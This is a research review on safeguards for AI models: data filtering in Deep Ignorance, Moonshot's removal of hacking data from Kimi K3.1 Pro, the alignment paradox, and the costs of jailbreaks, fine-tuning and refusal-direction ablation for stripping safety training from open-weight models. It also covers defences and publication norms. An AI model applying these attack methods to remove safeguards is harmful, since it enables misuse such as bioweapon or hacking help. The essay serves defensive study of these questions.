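In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning about dual-use biology by filtering text on the subject out of its pretraining data. A program searched every document for terms taken from 24,453 papers on such subjects. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier then determined which of the remaining documents to exclude. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

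The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. Removing them had no apparent effect on abilities outside biology.

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the biology part of WMDP, the usual test of hazardous knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, filtered models scored about as well as chance.

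The table compares filtering with circuit breakers, which add a safeguard after the model has learned the material.

| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on dual-use biology papers | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | No knowledge regained | Fails quickly |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer also in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

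A model with both safeguards also resisted when the answer was in the prompt, but it too failed against the combined attack.

The fine-tuning attack used about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand, but it took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues think attackers would find good training data harder to obtain than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But only one attacker has to assemble it, because others can copy the dataset or the fine-tuned model.

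Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. In the same study, another group's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information from a few documents to explain a laboratory technique, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost anywhere.

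### Does slow relearning mean that the knowledge is gone?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the interpretation of the fine-tuning result. It reports that changing the unfiltered model's parameterisation, meaning how its weights express the same function, can easily reproduce the filtered models' apparent resistance.

A toy model shows how this is possible. Suppose a model computes $wx$. A developer could instead store $u=100w$ and compute $(u/100)x$, which gives the same output. In plain gradient descent, the gradient with respect to $u$ is 100 times smaller, and each change in $u$ changes $w$ by only a hundredth as much. The model therefore learns 10,000 times more slowly at the same learning rate. An attacker who noticed this could raise the learning rate to compensate.

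*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance after accounting for parameterisation. This weakens the claim that filtered models are hard to retrain, but not the finding that they had little knowledge of the subject before fine-tuning. That finding matters more for attacks that only steer the model.

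Attempts to improve on filtering raise the same question. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. While training a model on a filtered corpus, they repeatedly adjusted it to make it worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as one trained with filtering alone. The token count alone does not show whether the model lost more knowledge or merely became slower to train.

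Some developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, out of its training data. But fine-tuning on the missing genomes can improve some of the model's dual-use abilities.

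### Why steering cannot supply missing knowledge

Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly. It answers 8% of all the questions correctly, and removing its refusals raises this to 80%. If filtering has reduced its accuracy on four-option questions to 25%, removing the refusals yields only guesses.

This follows from the general steering formula, which multiplies the probability of each answer by $\exp(\lambda s)$. If the model assigns four answers equal probability, steering can favour the right one only if the score $s$ already distinguishes it from the others, so the knowledge has to come from the score. A refusal vector contains no such knowledge. It is a few thousand numbers, which the program adds unchanged whatever the question. Goodfire's *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* likewise advises customers to fine-tune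 if they want a model to learn something new.

In a nearly direct test, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues optimised changes to the activations at five layers so that a model would answer 32 biology questions correctly, then applied the same changes to other questions. The changes were surprisingly effective against filtered models when the models could see all the answer options, but not when they rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the changes taught the models tricks for multiple-choice questions instead of biology.

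An attacker can still give a filtered model dangerous knowledge by putting a document in the prompt or connecting the model to a search tool. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well on them when the abstract was in the prompt. They note that a person with the same search tool could find the document without the model, so the added danger may be small. A model could still help someone understand the document or combine it with others, which a test of short answers hardly measures.

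A second model can supply knowledge too. When Liu, Han and colleagues improved GPT-3.5's answers about recent events, the new facts came from the small models that guided it. An attacker could guide a filtered model the same way, but would first need another model that knows the dangerous material.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes in detail how Moonshot tried to limit a dangerous ability in one of the strongest open-weight models. The company noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as training progressed, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed the material from both before releasing the weights and kept the general coding tasks.

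Moonshot tested the result on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older Kimi K3 scored 33%. The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

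The effect was probably small for two reasons. Writing an exploit depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas the biology questions in *Deep Ignorance* depend on particular facts. The removal also came late. Kimi's launch post describes the new model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started from weights already trained on the earlier model's data.

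Maier reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that it said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot did not claim to have made the model harmless. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot ran the test internally, so outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed models. But few developers publish results with and without a safeguard, and these figures show how little this one achieved.

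Refusals are unlikely to make up the difference. British and American government testers found that the older Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Even if the newer model refuses more often, anyone who downloads it can try to remove the refusals.

### What researchers publish and withhold

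Carlini and colleagues handled their extraction attack much as security researchers would a software flaw. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting parts of its models, warned every service they knew to be vulnerable, and deleted the extracted data. They published after the affected companies had defences in place. At OpenAI's request, they did not reveal the width of the GPT-3.5 models, and they never extracted those models' full matrices.

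Delaying publication of an attack works when someone can fix the flaw. OpenAI and Google could change their interfaces for every customer at once, but nobody can update all the existing copies of an open-weight model. If researchers delay publishing an attack on such a model, the developer can use the time only to protect its next release.

Papers on steering tend to withhold examples but publish the method. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* warns that its safety vectors could be reversed. It redacts harmful text from its examples and recommends filtering a model's outputs, but the redactions don't make the method harder to reuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents that their filter had removed. These would have been more useful to an attacker than the redacted text, as a convenient dataset for fine-tuning.

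The main argument for publishing attacks is that other people will find them anyway. Carlini and colleagues note that a second group discovered the same flaw at about the same time, and that documenting it early helps protect future systems. Defenders also need the details. ReFAT and ART both reproduce a published attack during training, and their makers could not have built either without knowing how to remove a refusal direction.

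The argument against publishing is stronger for finished tools than for ideas. The sharp rise in altered models followed the release of the free one-command program, more than a year after the method was published, though the program may not be the only cause. Researchers can publish their equations and results without releasing easy-to-use software, and other specialists can still check the work. This only delays the spread of such tools, because those specialists can also write the software and release it themselves.

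## Does progress in steering make attacks cheaper?

A new steering method helps attackers only if it gets them harmful answers with fewer resources than their existing methods require. The strongest argument that new methods do this comes from *The AI Alignment Paradox*, which first appeared as a preprint in May 2024. The paper claims more broadly that better alignment makes a model easier to misalign.

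### The alignment paradox

To make a model behave well, developers have to teach it the distinction between good and bad behaviour. The more cleanly the model separates that distinction from everything else it represents, the easier it is for someone to reverse it and leave the rest unchanged. The column describes three ways to reverse it.

An attacker with access to a model's internals can add a steering vector to its activations. In the column's example, the activations just before a reply that favours Vladimir Putin differ from those before a neutral reply by roughly the same vector, whatever the question. In a weakly aligned model, the two sets of activations overlap, so adding a fixed vector often fails to produce the intended reply.

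An attacker who can only change the input can draw out the bad behaviour with a prompt, for instance one that asks the model to play a character. The column presents this as a dilemma for developers, because a long enough prompt can amplify bad behaviour they leave in the model, but removing nearly all of it sharpens the distinction that the prompt exploits.

An attacker can also use a second model, which the column calls a value editor, to change the first model's output. To train the editor, the attacker needs pairs of texts that differ only in their slant. An aligned model may refuse to add propaganda to a neutral text, but it will readily remove propaganda from a slanted one. The attacker can then train the editor on those pairs in reverse, so that it learns to add propaganda. A government that cannot build its own chatbot could pass its citizens' questions to a foreign one and edit the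 answers. No safeguard inside the aligned model can prevent this, because the editing happens outside it. But an editor can only change the slant of an answer, not supply dangerous details that the model withheld.

### How much bad behaviour is enough

The column reports no experiments of its own. Its claim about prompts relies on *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), which uses the same kind of mixture as Wei and colleagues' theory of in-context attacks. The mixture gives weight $\alpha$ to a badly behaved component $P_-$ and the remaining weight to a well-behaved one.

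If $\beta$ measures how different the two components are, a prompt of

$$\frac1\beta\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\ln4\right)$$

sentences typical of $P_-$ is enough to bring the model's behaviour within $\varepsilon$ of the bad component's. Under these assumptions, no value of $\alpha$ above zero is safe. A protective system prompt raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. Choosing the best of $n$ replies adds only $\ln n/\beta$ sentences, which is less than one sentence for $n=100$ and $\beta=5$.

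Alignment can make the required prompt longer or shorter. It lowers $\alpha$, which lengthens the prompt, but it may also raise $\beta$, which shortens it. For agreeableness and opposition to immigration, the two behaviours they compared, Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was about five times as high for the chat version of Llama 2 13B as for the pretrained version.

Suppose a pretrained model has $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=4$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the formula gives a required prompt length of 1.7 sentences. If alignment lowers $\alpha$ to one in a million and raises $\beta$ to 20, the required length falls to 0.9 sentences. With $\beta$ at 20, alignment would have to push $\alpha$ below about $2\times10^{-13}$ to require a longer prompt than the pretrained model does.

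This is a possible mechanism for the paradox, but Wolf and colleagues leave it as a conjecture. The formula gives a sufficient prompt length, so shorter prompts may work on either model. They also had to use a separately fine-tuned model as a stand-in for $P_-$, because nobody can extract the real component. A pretrained model already produces undesired output with little prompting, so a higher $\beta$ does not mean that alignment made the model worse.

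Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, carried out a similar analysis for steering vectors. Let $B$ be the probability of good behaviour minus the probability of bad behaviour, $B_0$ its value without steering, and $r$ the steering strength. Then

$$B(r)\ge\tanh\big(kr+\operatorname{arctanh}B_0\big),$$

where $k$ is larger the better the vector separates good answers from bad ones. In other words, steering raises the log-odds of good behaviour by at least $2kr$. Under the same assumptions, an opposite vector lowers them by at least as much.

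To bring a model that behaves well 95% of the time down to 50%, an attacker needs a strength of at most $1.47/k$. For a model that behaves well 99.5% of the time, this limit is $2.65/k$, which is 80% higher. This improvement in alignment therefore makes the attack easier only if it also raises $k$ by more than 80%. As with prompts, the separation has to grow faster than the bad behaviour shrinks.

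A higher $k$ would also preserve more of the model's ability. The analysis predicts that the drop in the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question is roughly proportional to $r^2$ when $r$ is small, so an attacker who needs half the strength loses only about a quarter as much quality. The researchers tested steering in both directions, making the pretrained Llama 2 13B less harmful and less racist, and the chat version more harmful and more racist. A strength of 2.5 was enough to change the behaviour substantially, with a moderate loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They did not compare models that differed only in how strongly developers had aligned them, which a test of the paradox would require.

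### How reliably steering isolates a property

Steering research reduces the resources an attack requires only if a control method isolates the property it targets and an attacker can use it to increase or decrease that property. The attacker also needs the right access, and the whole procedure must take fewer resources than the alternatives.

Steering often isolates the intended property poorly. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that vectors for many behaviours shifted the model's output in the wrong direction on a large number of inputs, and that some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs.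 *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes such failures mainly to training examples whose activation differences point in inconsistent directions, rather than to variation in the size of those differences.

Braun and colleagues also found that behaviours were easier to steer when the activations for positive and negative examples were better separated. This supports the paradox's starting point. However, they compared different behaviours, while the paradox concerns what happens to the same behaviour as alignment improves.

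Prompting and fine-tuning often control a model better than steering does. *AxBench* (2025) compared methods for making two Gemma 2 models work a given concept into their replies. Prompting did best on average, followed by fine-tuning. Only one steering method came close, and only on the smaller model. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this result by showing that SAE features can nearly match lightweight fine-tuning if researchers use labelled data to select the features.

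These results matter less to attackers than to developers. A developer needs steering to work on nearly every input, while an attacker can try again or choose another vector. A user can also get a model to express a concept by asking for it in a prompt, but an aligned model will not stop refusing just because someone asks. Refusal seems unusually easy to isolate. Arditi and colleagues found an effective direction in all 13 models they studied, although in some newer models an attacker has to remove several directions.

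### Whether safer models are easier to reverse

Sign inversion works mathematically, but the evidence is mixed on whether better alignment makes it more damaging. In Zhou and colleagues' controlled test of emulated disalignment, safer models had more harmful reversed versions at most alignment strengths, but not at the strongest.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a wider comparison, mostly of fine-tuning attacks. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each combination, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1.

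In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models were generally less harmful after tampering than their base versions. The 4-billion-parameter model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models were more harmful than the base models, most clearly at the smallest size. But they refused about as often after tampering as the base models did, and scored higher because their harmful answers were better written. The higher scores look more like a side effect of teaching a model to write good answers than of teaching it right from wrong.

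*EVA* (2025), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports that models with more alignment training were sometimes more easily deceived by malicious pop-ups posing as system alerts. It suggests that this training taught them to defer to system-level commands. If so, the attack exploits obedience rather than reversing a distinction between good and bad.

### Who has the necessary access

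Most attackers can alter activations only in open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards on these models are much easier to remove than those on closed ones. It notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and that the main concern is determined attackers, who may also use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Some closed models have been vulnerable to a cheap attack that does not depend on steering. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how researchers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. The paper cites this as a reason not to focus on restricting open weights, but closed models differ from open ones in that the company can screen its customers' training data or close the fine-tuning service.

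### What an attack costs

An attack has four kinds of cost: getting access to the model ($A$), discovering or building the attack ($D$), the computation for each answer ($c$), and the loss of output quality. If a share $q$ of the answers is good enough for the attacker's purpose, then over $n$ answers

$$\text{cost per useful answer}=\frac{A+D+nc}{nq}.$$

Suppose access is free, building the attack costs $5, and each of 1,000 answers costs one cent, with 40% of them useful. Each useful answer then costs 3.75 cents. Halving the cost of building the attack lowers this to about 3.1 cents, while doubling the share of useful answers lowers it to about 1.9 cents. Once an attacker can reuse an attack, the share of useful answers matters more than the cost of building it.

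The published figures for attacks come from different years and models. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) described an attack that cost under $200, including generating the training examples. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, removed the safety training of Llama 3 in minutes with standard fine-tuning methods. *The Trojan Example* (2025) estimates the cost of an automated prompting attack that rewrites a request up to five times.

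| Method | Computing cost | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 2023 | Under $200 for a 70-billion-parameter model | Weights and harmful examples |
| Fine-tuning, 2024 | Under $0.50 for 8 billion parameters, under $2.50 for 70 billion | Weights and harmful examples |
| Fine-tuning through a company's service | Under $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo | An account and ten examples |
| Removing the refusal direction, 2024 | Under $5 for 70 billion parameters | Weights and harmful requests |
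| Automated prompting, 2025 | Under 2 cents per request to GPT-4o | Access to the model's interface |
| Using a base model | Nothing to remove | Weights of a base model |

Most of these figures are upper limits, so they don't show whether fine-tuning or removing the refusal direction is cheaper. Computation costs very little in both cases. Prompting is the cheapest way to get a single answer, but the attacker pays again for every request. At these prices, $5 would buy about 270 automated prompt attacks, while an altered model can answer any number of requests for the cost of running it.

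Finding a refusal direction to remove takes less effort than fine-tuning, because the attacker needs no harmful answers to train on. Kuo and colleagues found that a search of 20 random configurations, a fifth of their full search, achieved on average 60% of the full search's attack success rate. But fine-tuning now needs less data too. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed safeguards with 51 harmful requests and answers. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes a defence based on deceiving attackers, cites a later method that needs only one unlabelled prompt.

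The clearest advantage of removing the refusal direction may be the quality of the model's answers. Dombrowski and colleagues report that it preserved answers to harmless open-ended questions better than fine-tuning did. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks were the most harmful, and the three strongest averaged 0.81 to 0.84. In their results, an attack on internal representations had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The two papers' results are compatible because that attack optimises changes to embeddings and does not remove a refusal direction.

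Each alternative can also damage quality. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost accuracy, the fine-tuned version of Qwen3 8B with the highest harmfulness score got 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Base models often follow instructions badly, which is probably why the base version of Mistral 7B scored only 0.31 for harmfulness before any attack, compared with 0.64 for the instruction-tuned version. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a test in which jailbreaks reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%.

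Removing refusals does not guarantee useful answers either. In another experiment that the same paper cites, projecting out a single vector raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Measuring attack success by compliance would greatly overstate what the attacker gained.

### How much of the fall in cost comes from steering

Attacks can become cheaper without any help from steering research. Let $C_m(t)$ be the cost of reaching a fixed goal with method $m$ at time $t$. The saving due to steering is

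$$S(t)=\min_{m\ne\text{steering}}C_m(t)-\min_m C_m(t),$$

which is zero whenever another method is at least as cheap. If we treat the published limits as actual prices, the computing cost of removing a 70-billion-parameter model's safety training fell from $200 to $2.50 between 2023 and 2024. That is an 80-fold fall, although the earlier figure includes making the training data. Removing the refusal direction for $5 contributed nothing to it.

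Volkov puts the computation required at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The reductions came from general improvements to fine-tuning, such as training fewer parameters, storing weights at lower precision and computing attention faster. Models of a given ability were also getting smaller. The 65-billion-parameter Llama 1, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 all scored about 68% on MMLU. These advances mostly serve harmless purposes, and they would have made attacks cheaper even if nobody had found a refusal direction.

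Attackers also gain more from removing safeguards as new generations of models become more capable, even if the attack costs the same. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests. In both the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, removing safeguards raised this score more in larger models. For example, if removal raises compliance from 5% to 95%, the score rises by 0.45 for a model with 50% accuracy and by 0.72 for one with 80% accuracy.

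The case that steering has made attacks easier is stronger when judged by the skill attackers need. Volkov notes that a high-quality jailbroken Llama 3 70B, which its makers labelled "abliterated", appeared publicly 20 days after the original. By 10a Labs' count, the number of new altered models per month nearly quadrupled after the one-command program came out. But fine-tuning is easy to share too. Volkov describes add-on files under 100 megabytes that remove the safeguards from any copy of a model. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't need to know how to remove refusals, whichever method its maker used.

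Steering would matter more if developers could block fine-tuning, because Kuo and colleagues showed that removing the refusal direction gets around defences designed only against fine-tuning. So far, developers haven't managed to block it. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, every model, including five with added defences, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The TAR defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 45% to about 18%. Some defences helped against a deliberately weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. One of them, Booster, reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07.

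### What defenders gain from the same research

Defenders also use the refusal direction, for example in the adversarial training methods that simulate its removal. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) cites a method that trains a model on longer refusals, which spread the refusal signal over many tokens. This reduced the success of removal from 70–80% to under 10%. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a defence that plants decoy directions to mislead the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. It reduced one attack's success on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) measures how closely a prompt's activations match the refusal direction at each layer and uses unusual patterns to detect jailbreaks.

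*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites another defence, which lets attackers remove refusals but trains the model to answer most hazardous questions with convincing falsehoods. This lowers $q$ in the cost formula. It also makes discovery harder, since an attacker who lacks the expertise to check the answers cannot tell whether the attack worked.

Better steering does not have to weaken safety by accident, either. Li and Kasneci removed much of the harmful effect of steering vectors while largely preserving their intended effect.

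Attackers can respond by changing their method. The program that *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested now includes arbitrary-rank ablation, which adjusts the weights directly, without finding a refusal direction, so that the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones. Across five pairs of older and newer models, the newer model's refusal rate on harmful requests after this attack differed from the older model's by between −26 and +34 percentage points. Each result comes from a single run, so it is too early to say whether the new method cancels any extra resistance that newer models have to direction-based methods.

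New defences also come too late for weights that are already public, whereas a company can retrain or withdraw a hosted model.

### Publication and the balance between attackers and defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a way to judge whether publishing research with harmful uses helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, when many AI researchers were borrowing arguments for openness from computer security.

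They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and could understand and apply it. They ask the same about defenders, as well as how many people would start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. They reject the argument that publication does no harm because another research group would soon publish the same result. In their view, researchers should instead ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. By this reasoning, a second group's discovery of Carlini and colleagues' extraction attack justifies publication only to the extent that it suggests attackers could have found the attack too.

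Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a discovery but could not have made it. For removing refusals, many people are in this zone. Few attackers would have worked out the method themselves, but a competent programmer can apply the published equations to any open-weight model. An easy-to-use tool adds people who could not have used the equations. The knowledge also transfers readily from attack to defence, as ReFAT shows.

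The last factor is how easily defenders can spread a fix. A hosted model resembles ordinary software in this respect, but released weights are closer to master-key locks, another of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Open-weight models are in one way harder to fix, because the person who would have to install the safer version may be the attacker.

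A paper on steering can therefore both help defend hosted models and make models already released less safe. It will help future open-weight models only if someone can turn it into a lasting defence, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that this will be hard.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication in computer security does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This reason applies less to steering attacks, which exploit the model itself. Their framework also leaves out the non-security benefits of open research.

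### The missing measurements

To test whether steering research makes attacks cheaper, researchers would have to fix a goal, such as a certain number of correct and usable answers, and record the cheapest way to reach it on each new model over several years, with and without steering. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* comes closest to this test, but it measures how many refusals remain after 100 search trials. It does not measure how much a persistent attacker would have to spend, or compare the result with the cost of fine-tuning or prompting.

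Most other evaluations do not control the resources an attack uses. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many comparisons leave each attack with its original search settings, so the attacks have different budgets. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes counting the arithmetic operations that an attack uses, including those of any helper models and judges, so that gradient searches and automated prompting can be compared on the same scale. But *Fair ASR* objects that a single total hides practical limits, such as the number of queries a provider allows, and that outsiders usually cannot calculate the total for closed models.

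Neither measure includes a person's time or skill, where steering research may have made the greatest difference. A trial could give beginners the same model and goal, randomly assign them different methods, and record how long they take and how useful the answers they get are. Researchers should also report whether the model reasons before it answers. *Fool's Gold* notes that tampering studies rarely report this, even though it affects the results and the attacker can choose the setting.

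Testing the paradox requires a separate experiment. Researchers would train a series of models from one base, strengthening safety in several different ways, and measure how cleanly each model's activations separate good behaviour from bad. They would then find the smallest intervention that reverses each model's behaviour and measure how much ability the model loses. Zhou and colleagues came closest to this with emulated disalignment, but they varied only the KL penalty and did not measure the separation in activations.
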